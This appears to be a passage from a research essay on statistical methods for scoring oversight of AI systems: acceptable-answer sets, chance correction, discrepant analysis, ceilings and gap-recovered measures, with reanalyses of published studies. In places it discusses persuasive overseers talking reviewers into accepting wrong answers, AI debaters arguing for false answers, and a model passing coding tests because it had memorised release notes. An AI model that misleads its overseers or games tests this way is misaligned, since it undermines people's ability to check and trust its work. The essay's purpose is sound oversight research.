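Larger acceptable sets are easier to match by chance. An overseer that picks one of the four options at random matches a single reference on 25% of the reports. With acceptable sets, it still has a 25% chance on each clear report but a 50% chance on each ambiguous one, so its expected score is (140 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 200 = 32.5%.

The usual correction rescales scores so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect overseer 100%:

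corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

| Scoring | Score | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 76.5% | 25% | 69% |
| Acceptable sets | 90% | 32.5% | 85% |

The overseer still gains from acceptable sets after this correction, so the gain isn't just a result of easier guessing. The correction matters more for comparisons between sets of items. If all 200 reports had two acceptable answers, random guessing would score 50%, and correction would lower a score of 90% to 80%.

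Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline. Suppose "unsupported conclusion" is the reference answer on 70 of the 200 reports and an acceptable answer on 100. An overseer that always gave this answer would score 35% against the single reference and 50% against the acceptable sets. Researchers should calculate this score for each option and report the highest as a baseline.

If verdicts are yes/no and both are acceptable on an item, every overseer passes, so the item doesn't measure skill. In the earlier yes/no version of the example, the overseer scored 93% overall and 90% on the clear reports. Random guessing would score (70 + 60) ÷ 200 = 65%. The corrected score is therefore (0.93 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35 = 80%. The clear reports alone give the same result, (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 80%.

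When every possible verdict on an item is defensible, researchers may as well leave the item out of the score and report how many they left out. They can recover some information from these items by asking the overseer for a reason with each verdict. For example, "supported" and "not supported" may both be defensible for a report, but an overseer that answers "not supported" because of a calculation error that isn't there has still made a mistake.

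### Why reviewing only disagreements inflates the score

Having experts review only the answers that differ from the reference would cost less. In our example, they would review 47 answers instead of 200. They would find 27 of the 47 defensible, which would raise the overseer's score to (153 + 27) ÷ 200 = 90%.

So far, we have assumed that the expert reference contains no errors. Suppose instead that on 4 of the 153 matches, the overseer and the expert made the same mistake. Reviewing only the disagreements would still give 90%, because nobody would look at those four. A full review would give (149 + 27) ÷ 200 = 88%.

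Reviewing disagreements can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the score. Even worthless reviewing raises it. For example, an overseer that guessed at random would match the reference on about 50 of the 200 reports, and if reviewers then accepted half of its other 150 answers by coin toss, its score would rise from 25% to 62.5%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect one and run a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. Hadgu criticised the method in 1996, as did Miller in 1998. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review from 2019, says the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

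Some studies still report scores revised in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that after further testing of 62 discrepant results, the new test's agreement with the comparison results on positive samples "improved to 95.3%". *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles the problem better. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers left the original scores unchanged because they had retested only the disagreements.

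### Sampling the agreements

Researchers can correct most of this bias by reviewing a random sample of the matches as well as all the disagreements. Suppose experts review 51 of the 153 matches and find one shared mistake. Each match in the sample represents three, so the estimate is three shared mistakes in total and a score of (150 + 27) ÷ 200 = 88.5%. Because the sample is small, the true number of shared mistakes could plausibly be from 1 to 13, which would put the score between 83.5% and 89.5%.

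Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system in which one language model answers questions about heart disease and another checks each claim against official guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that the checker had rejected and found that only 284 contradicted the guidelines.

To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a stronger model judged 300 claims that the checker had accepted. It disputed 11. A physician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289 without seeing any model's verdict.

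| Accepted claims | In the sample of 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the stronger model | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 |

Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the sample gives

(11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) + (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) = 3.2%.

Simply dividing the five errors by the 100 reviewed claims would give 5%. (The paper says that the unweighted figure would be roughly three times too high, but it is only about 1.6 times the weighted one.)

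Applying the 3.2% error rate to the 14,274 claims the checker accepted, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of them were wrong. By this estimate, the checker missed more errors than the 284 it caught. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on five errors and one physician's judgement, and the 95% interval runs from 95 to 963 missed errors. Auditing only the rejected claims could not have produced even this rough estimate.

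In the study, disputed claims were wrong 27% of the time and undisputed ones about 2%, so a second judge's objections can help experts find likely errors. Researchers still need to sample the undisputed claims, which were so much more numerous that they accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated errors in this sample.

### Lenient and strict rescoring

A new acceptable set should be able to take credit away as well as add it, because the original key can be wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that a well-known classifier could not identify even after trying 324 crops of each. About half came from ImageNet, so Guo could use ReImageNet's labels as their acceptable sets. By those labels, the benchmark's key had no correct answer for 32% of these ImageNet images.

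Lenient scoring accepted both the original labels and ReImageNet's. Strict scoring accepted only labels for objects that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. The table shows the best of 103 models. The starting scores differ because strict scoring leaves out images that contain no object on ImageNet's list.

| Scoring | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 62.5% | 70.5% |
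| Strict | 64.3% | 65.3% |

Under strict scoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for the 13% of its original successes in which it had named an object that wasn't there. It had about twice as many successes as errors, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The remaining one-point gain could be due to chance. Almost all of the eight-point gain under lenient scoring therefore came from keeping credit for wrong answers.

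The inflation is probably unusually large here because ImageNet-Hard has so many wrong labels, but it occurs whenever researchers add newly accepted answers to an old key without checking the answers already in it.

### An audit that reversed two judges' order

Corrected references can also change which overseer looks better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV, a cheap AI judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. In one task, each judge decided whether an answer was supported by evidence or "hallucinated". The researchers then audited the labels for 240 answers in this task and 750 response pairs in two others.

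One team member reviewed all 163 items on which either judge disagreed with the label, plus 20 on which both judges agreed with it. This person did not see the labels or the judges' verdicts. The team had planned to use a second human reviewer but used another AI model instead. An author settled the 39 items on which the human and the AI differed.

| Answers checked against evidence (240) | JEV | GPT-6 |
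|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Labels corrected by people | 95.8% | 98.3% |

Most of the rise in both scores came from 26 answers on which both judges had contradicted the label. The reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them, so these were reference errors rather than ambiguous items. Correcting them raised both scores equally. The judges' order reversed because of ten other answers, on which they disagreed. The original labels matched JEV on six of these and GPT-6 on four, but the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on eight and JEV on two.

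Both corrected scores may be too high, because the reviewers checked only 6 of the 204 answers on which both judges matched the label. All six labels held up, but if one in ten of the 204 labels were wrong, a random sample of six would contain no wrong labels more than half the time. Any errors the reviewers missed there would lower both judges' scores equally, so they could not explain the reversal. Reviewing every item on which either judge disagrees with the label covers every item on which the judges disagree with each other.

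In the audit, reviewers could mark both responses in a pair as acceptable, but Li and colleagues counted this as indecisive and kept the original label. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, both judges lost credit on six pairs where reviewers accepted either response. Crediting those six would raise each judge's score by 1.7 points, but the increase would not be evidence of skill, because either choice would have passed.

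### Tests that reject correct code

Software tests can serve as an acceptable set without anyone listing the answers, because in principle they accept any code that works. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. Three experts independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release.

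OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. In all, 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws:

- On 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task did not require. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
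- On 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

Tests that require unnecessary details make the set of acceptable answers too small. Tests for features missing from the task description are a different problem, because they enforce a requirement that only the test writers knew about.

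The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model often failed, and faulty references tend to be more common among those tasks. In ImageNet, Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, compared with 11.1% of images overall. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, had serious flaws. We cannot learn from it how often the tests accepted code that didn't work, so we cannot use it to calculate corrected scores.

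Some models also passed for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a project's release notes, which included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify. The model could therefore pick the one of several reasonable answers that the tests would accept, like an overseer that has learned which reading an expert prefers.

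OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in its place and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Persuasive wrong answers

When experts build an acceptable set by reviewing the overseer's answers, a persuasive overseer may talk them into accepting wrong ones. A fixed key avoids this problem if experts write it before the overseer starts work.

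The less accurate overseer could score higher if reviewers accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of defensible answers. Overseer 1 gives defensible answers 90% of the time, and reviewers accept 10% of its wrong ones. Overseer 2 gives defensible answers 80% of the time but argues so well that reviewers accept 60% of its wrong ones. Overseer 1 would score 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 10% = 86.5%, and Overseer 2 would score 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%.

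There is some evidence that presentation sways AI reviewers. Li and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers in which one was better. JEV chose correctly 85.4% of the time when both answers were written in the same style, but only 76.6% when the worse one was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy barely changed, falling from 91.8% to 90.1%. Elaborate writing differs from a deliberate argument, and we can't infer from these results how human experts would react. But in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, some human adjudicators changed their verdicts after reading an AI judge's comments.

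Hiding the overseer's arguments from reviewers removes much of the opportunity for persuasion. Reviewers can see the answer and a short, neutral statement of the reading, then check the answer themselves. Hiding the arguments is harder when the answer is itself a long argument, such as a critique of a research paper.

Researchers can also measure how persuasive an overseer is. They can choose items on which experts have established that an answer is wrong, ask the overseer to defend that answer, and mix its defenses in with the other answers under review. The share that reviewers accept estimates how often they accept the overseer's own wrong answers. Suppose reviewers accept 88% of Overseer 2's own answers, 60% of its planted answers, and 95% of answers known to be defensible. The Rogan–Gladen formula then estimates that (0.88 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 80% of its own answers are defensible.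 If the planted answers are easier to detect than the overseer's real mistakes, the correction will be too small.

It also helps to separate the newly credited answers that an expert had independently proposed from those that only the overseer proposed. Persuasion cannot explain why an expert gave the same answer before seeing the overseer's work. If nearly all of an overseer's extra credit comes from answers that no expert had proposed, the overseer may have seen something the experts missed, or may have fooled them. Other experts should review those answers more closely. If the available experts still cannot recognise the mistakes, no admission rule will keep the wrong answers out.

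## Comparing oversight methods and reporting the result

Most oversight studies compare methods, such as people working alone and people working with an AI assistant. Dividing both scores by the same ceiling cannot change which is higher. If one method scores 68% and another 76.5%, a ceiling of 85% turns these into 80% and 90%. The ratio also stays the same, but the difference grows from 8.5 points to 10. Crediting any defensible answer can change which method scores higher, because a method may affect which reading overseers adopt as well as how often they make mistakes.

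### Gains that come only from a change of reading

Suppose people judge the 200 reports once without help and once with an AI assistant. Both times, they give defensible answers 80% of the time, on clear and ambiguous reports alike. Without help, half of their defensible answers on the ambiguous reports match the expert's. With help, 75% match, because the assistant favours the expert's reading. Its developers may have trained it on verdicts from similar experts.

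| | Without help | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 140 clear reports | 112 | 112 |
| Matches on the 60 ambiguous reports | 24 | 36 |
| Measured accuracy | 68% | 74% |
| Measured accuracy divided by 85% | 80% | 87% |
| Defensible-answer rate | 80% | 80% |

Measured accuracy rises by six points although overseers make as many mistakes as before. Dividing by the 85% ceiling increases the false gain to seven points. That ceiling assumes overseers choose their readings independently of the expert, which is no longer true once they have the assistant.

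A real improvement can also be hidden when people change which reading they choose. If a different assistant raised the defensible-answer rate to 88% but led people away from the expert's reading, and only 25% of their defensible answers on ambiguous reports matched the expert's, measured accuracy would stay at 68%.

Reporting results separately for clear and ambiguous items helps expose both problems. In the table, the assistant makes no difference on the clear reports, and the whole gain comes from the ambiguous ones. This pattern is a reason to doubt the gain but doesn't disprove it, because an assistant could really help most with reports that are hard to interpret. Experts have to review the actual answers to find out. If the instructions made the expert's reading binding, the six-point gain would be real.

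Recent comparisons still rely on raw accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI models that start with different answers to an expert-level question. In a standard debate, neither model may change its answer. In the paper's alternative, the models look for the source of their disagreement and may switch sides before a weaker judge decides. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

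Jiang and colleagues assume one true answer per question. If a question has two defensible answers, collaborating models might settle on the one the question's writer probably intended, which would raise the score without correcting any mistake. But for ambiguity to explain collaboration's whole gain over debate, at least 26% of the questions would have to be ambiguous, even if judges matched the key on half of the ambiguous questions after a debate and on all of them after collaboration. Ambiguity could more easily explain part of the gain, especially since the method focuses on questions that divide two capable models.

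### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often want to know how much of the distance to expert performance a method covers. The usual measure is

gap recovered = (score with the method − baseline score) ÷ (top score − baseline score).

This measure comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, where Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labels its training data. The baseline is the weak model's score, and the top score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. Both scores come from the same test, so ambiguous questions lower both. An oversight study that assumes a top score of 100% loses this protection, because ambiguous questions lower its baseline but not its top score.

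The choice of top score matters a great deal. The table shows the share recovered by a rise from 68% to 76.5%.

| Top score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 80% | 71% |

If the ceiling is 85% and its assumptions hold, the defensible-answer rate rose from 80% to 90%. The method eliminated half of the overseer's mistakes, so 50% is the right figure. Using the ceiling as the top score always gives the same result as correcting both scores and then measuring the gap to 100%.

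The measure also has the ceiling's weaknesses. The assistant that only changed people's readings would appear to recover (74 − 68) ÷ (85 − 68) = 35% of the gap.

Adjusting the top score can reverse a comparison between tasks, unlike dividing two scores by the same ceiling. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 68% to 76.5% on a task with an 85% ceiling, and from 68% to 80% on a clearer task with a 98% ceiling. Measured against 100%, the method recovers more of the gap on the clearer task (38% against 27%), but measured against each task's own ceiling, it recovers less (40% against 50%).

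Expert scores can be as uncertain as ceilings. In the 2022 experiment, people working with the model recovered 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU. But the expert score of 90% was a guess. The share would be 65% if experts scored 85%, and 48% if they scored 95%.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Most studies have answers from two experts on only a small number of items. Suppose a second expert independently answers a random 50 of the 200 reports and agrees with the first on about 85%. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 50), or about 5 percentage points, so the ceiling has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. Correcting a measured accuracy of 76.5% could then give anything from 81% to 102%. If accuracy rose from 68% to 76.5%, the share of the gap recovered could be anything from 32% to 120%.

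The 76.5% comes from only 200 reports, so it has sampling error that these ranges leave out. Allowing for error in both the 76.5% and the ceiling gives a corrected range of about 79% to 103%. If the second expert answered all 200 reports, the margin on the ceiling would fall to about 5 points, and the range from the ceiling's error alone would narrow to 85–96%.

An uncertain ceiling matters less for deciding which of two methods is better, because researchers divide both scores by the same ceiling. They can therefore test the difference between the raw scores and use the ceiling only to estimate the size of the improvement, provided that neither method changes the overseers' readings.

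The bootstrap is a convenient way to combine all these errors. It estimates how much a result would vary between studies by repeatedly resampling the data from one study:

1. Draw 200 reports at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each report brings all its data with it, including the verdicts under both methods and every expert's answer. If only 50 reports have two expert answers, draw 50 from that group and 150 from the rest.
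2. Recalculate both measured accuracies and the ceiling from the new sample.
3. Calculate the corrected scores, the difference between them and the gap recovered.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Researchers need to re-estimate the ceiling in each resample, because an interval computed with the ceiling fixed at 85% leaves out what is often the largest source of error. They should also keep any corrected scores above 100%. If the resampled ceiling often falls close to the baseline, the gap recovered will vary widely between resamples, and it is better not to report it.

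Resampling reports does not cover every source of uncertainty. If a few people judge all the reports, researchers should resample the people as well. With only one or two experts, the bootstrap provides little information about how the result would change with other experts. It also cannot detect a false assumption. In the example where the assistant changed only people's readings, a study with many thousands of reports would produce a very narrow interval around a seven-point gain that is not real.

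### Applying the checks to the Recchia experiments

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written research advice helps people check an AI system's answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was correct on 75% of the questions, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide this research.

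The group with research advice averaged 73% and the group without it 74%. From the published averages and standard deviations, we calculate a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for the effect of the advice. This interval applies only to these 48 questions. Results varied more between questions than between people, so a new set of questions could give a noticeably different estimate.

Experts verified the answer key, but Recchia and colleagues do not report how often two experts agree when they answer independently, so we cannot estimate a ceiling. Correcting for one would not change the comparison, since a 90% ceiling would make the two scores 81% and 82%.

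Crediting defensible answers would in effect remove every question on which both options are defensible. This is unlikely to reveal a large hidden benefit. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a gain of about four questions out of 48. To hide such a gain, the advice would have to lead every participant in one group to answer against the key on at least four ambiguous questions, while everyone in the other group chose the key's answer. If the advice lowered agreement with the key by a more plausible 25 percentage points on each ambiguous question, at least 16 of the 48 questions would have to be ambiguous, which is hard to believe because experts had checked that each one had a clear answer.

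Ambiguity is a greater concern for the experiment's other main finding, that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when that answer was wrong. This finding depends on the 12 questions where GPT-4's answer differed from the key. If even one of those answers was also defensible, that would affect 8% of these questions. The finding probably holds, because experts examined the questions again when they rated the research advice. But they were judging whether the advice would help, and were not asked to look for a second defensible answer.

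A longer version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, which recovers 36% of the gap to 100%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have recovered more of the gap, 44%, by copying its answers.

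A lower ceiling would raise both figures but wouldn't change this conclusion, because the participants gained 16 points, four-fifths of the 20 they could have gained by copying the model's answers, whatever the ceiling is. A study that reports the gap recovered should therefore also report how much of it an overseer would recover by always accepting the model's answer.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers identified these questions from mismatches with the key, so this finding would also benefit from an independent check for ambiguity.

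The reanalysis of the 2022 experiment has a similar problem. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, without critically assessing its arguments. This explanation may be right, but difficult or ambiguous questions could also lead to longer conversations and fewer matches with the key.

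### What the published data permit

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing expert data, though mostly for different questions. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical questions. GPT-4 had disagreed with the official answer on four-fifths of these questions, so they are not a random sample. Neither clinician gave the official answer on 97 questions (30%).

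Recchia and colleagues could not determine whether these 97 questions were very hard, had a faulty key, or had different answers under British and American medical practice, so they labelled the questions unreliable and left them out of their main results. This removes many doubtful questions, but some of the other 222 may still be ambiguous. If experts split evenly between two answers, one of which is the key, at least one of two clinicians will match the key 75% of the time.

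The clinicians' answers were also not independent of the model, because they could see GPT-4's response. Partway through, the researchers told them that GPT-4 had done badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the key then rose from 46% to 58%, while the other clinicians' agreement, based on a second set of answers they shared, barely changed. Agreement figures collected this way are a poor basis for a ceiling.

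The collection has more useful data for studies where overseers look for flaws. Experts reviewed AI-written arguments and marked each sentence that had serious problems. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 80% of the sentences about surgery and 84% of those about Lojban. Nearly all of these reviews were independent, so researchers can use the figures as rough ceilings for an overseer scored against one reviewer. An overseer that matched a surgical reviewer on 72% of sentences would have a corrected score of 72/80, or 90%. That score may be too high, because some of the disagreement probably comes from reviewers' mistakes.

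The Lojban reviews also show that a disputed question can still have one best answer. One expert objected that neither option was grammatical in 18 of 48 questions. The other replied that speakers disagree about the rule, but that the official answer was clearly better. Crediting both options on these questions would reward the worse answer.

The most direct check of the main experiment would be to have three new experts answer the 48 questions independently. That would take 144 answers, while participants gave more than 5,000. Recchia and colleagues have published their data and code, so if the files include each participant's answers, other researchers could rescore the experiment without repeating it.

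### Score differences instead of judge accuracy

Even with a perfect reference, judge accuracy may be the wrong way to compare oversight methods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a method in which an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On their sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be very accurate while providing no oversight.

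They propose measuring how much a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth. For each question, the system argues for the true answer in one run and for a false one in another. If the judge gives the true answer probability p(T) in the first run and the false answer probability p(F) in the second, the agent score difference is

log p(T) − log p(F).

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which correctly shows that lying would work as well as telling the truth.

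This is an advantage over judge accuracy, but the measure still requires one answer to be true and the other false. If both are defensible, a good judge should find a sound argument for either one convincing, so the score difference will be close to zero even if the method works well.

The researchers' experiments used a version of the score that avoids infinite values and simplifies to 2 × (p(T) − p(F)). Suppose a judge gives p(T) = 0.8 and p(F) = 0.4 on the 140 clear reports, and 0.8 to both answers on the 60 ambiguous ones. The average score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56. If another method teaches the judge to prefer the expert's reading, so that the alternative gets only 0.5 on ambiguous reports, the average rises to 0.74, even though the AI system has no more reason to be truthful than before.

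Dividing by the 85% ceiling would not fix this, because the ceiling measures how often answers match. Researchers should calculate the score difference only for questions where experts have confirmed that the answer labelled false is indefensible.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 mathematics problems. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, while a judge without arguments scored 1.24. When the judge could question a single AI system that argued for one answer, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. These problems normally have one right answer, so ambiguity is probably rare. But a language model wrote the false answers, some by deliberately misreading the problem, and the debaters had instructions to find a "plausible interpretation" that would make their answer right. An expert should check that no such interpretation is reasonable.

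Ambiguous questions could not easily explain the largest differences. One question can change the gap between two methods' average scores by at most 0.04, so it would take at least 22 ambiguous questions to account for the poor result of questioning a single system. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is less secure, because as few as five ambiguous questions could account for it and the published results table gives no margins of error.

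The same calculation is not possible with the Recchia data because, in the main experiment, GPT-4 argued only for the answer it had chosen. Nobody knows how participants would have responded if it had argued for the other one. The experiment does test whether people using a method do better than they would by trusting the model, which the score difference does not measure. A study could report both this comparison and the score difference.

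### What to report

To check a correction, readers need the figures that went into it. The example below covers the 200 reports that people judged with and without an assistant, and assumes that experts reviewed every answer.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 68% without help and 74% with the assistant, scored against one expert |
| Target | The defensible-answer rate, because the instructions did not require a particular reading |
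| Expert data | One expert answered all 200 reports. Three others independently judged every answer without knowing who gave it, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. |
| Assumptions | The review accepted all defensible answers and rejected all wrong ones. |
| Corrected range | 80% in both conditions. The difference is 0 points, with a 95% interval of about −8 to +8 if errors in the two conditions are unrelated. |
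| Clear items | 80% correct in both conditions |
| Ambiguous items | 40% matched the expert without help and 60% with the assistant, but 80% were defensible in both conditions. |
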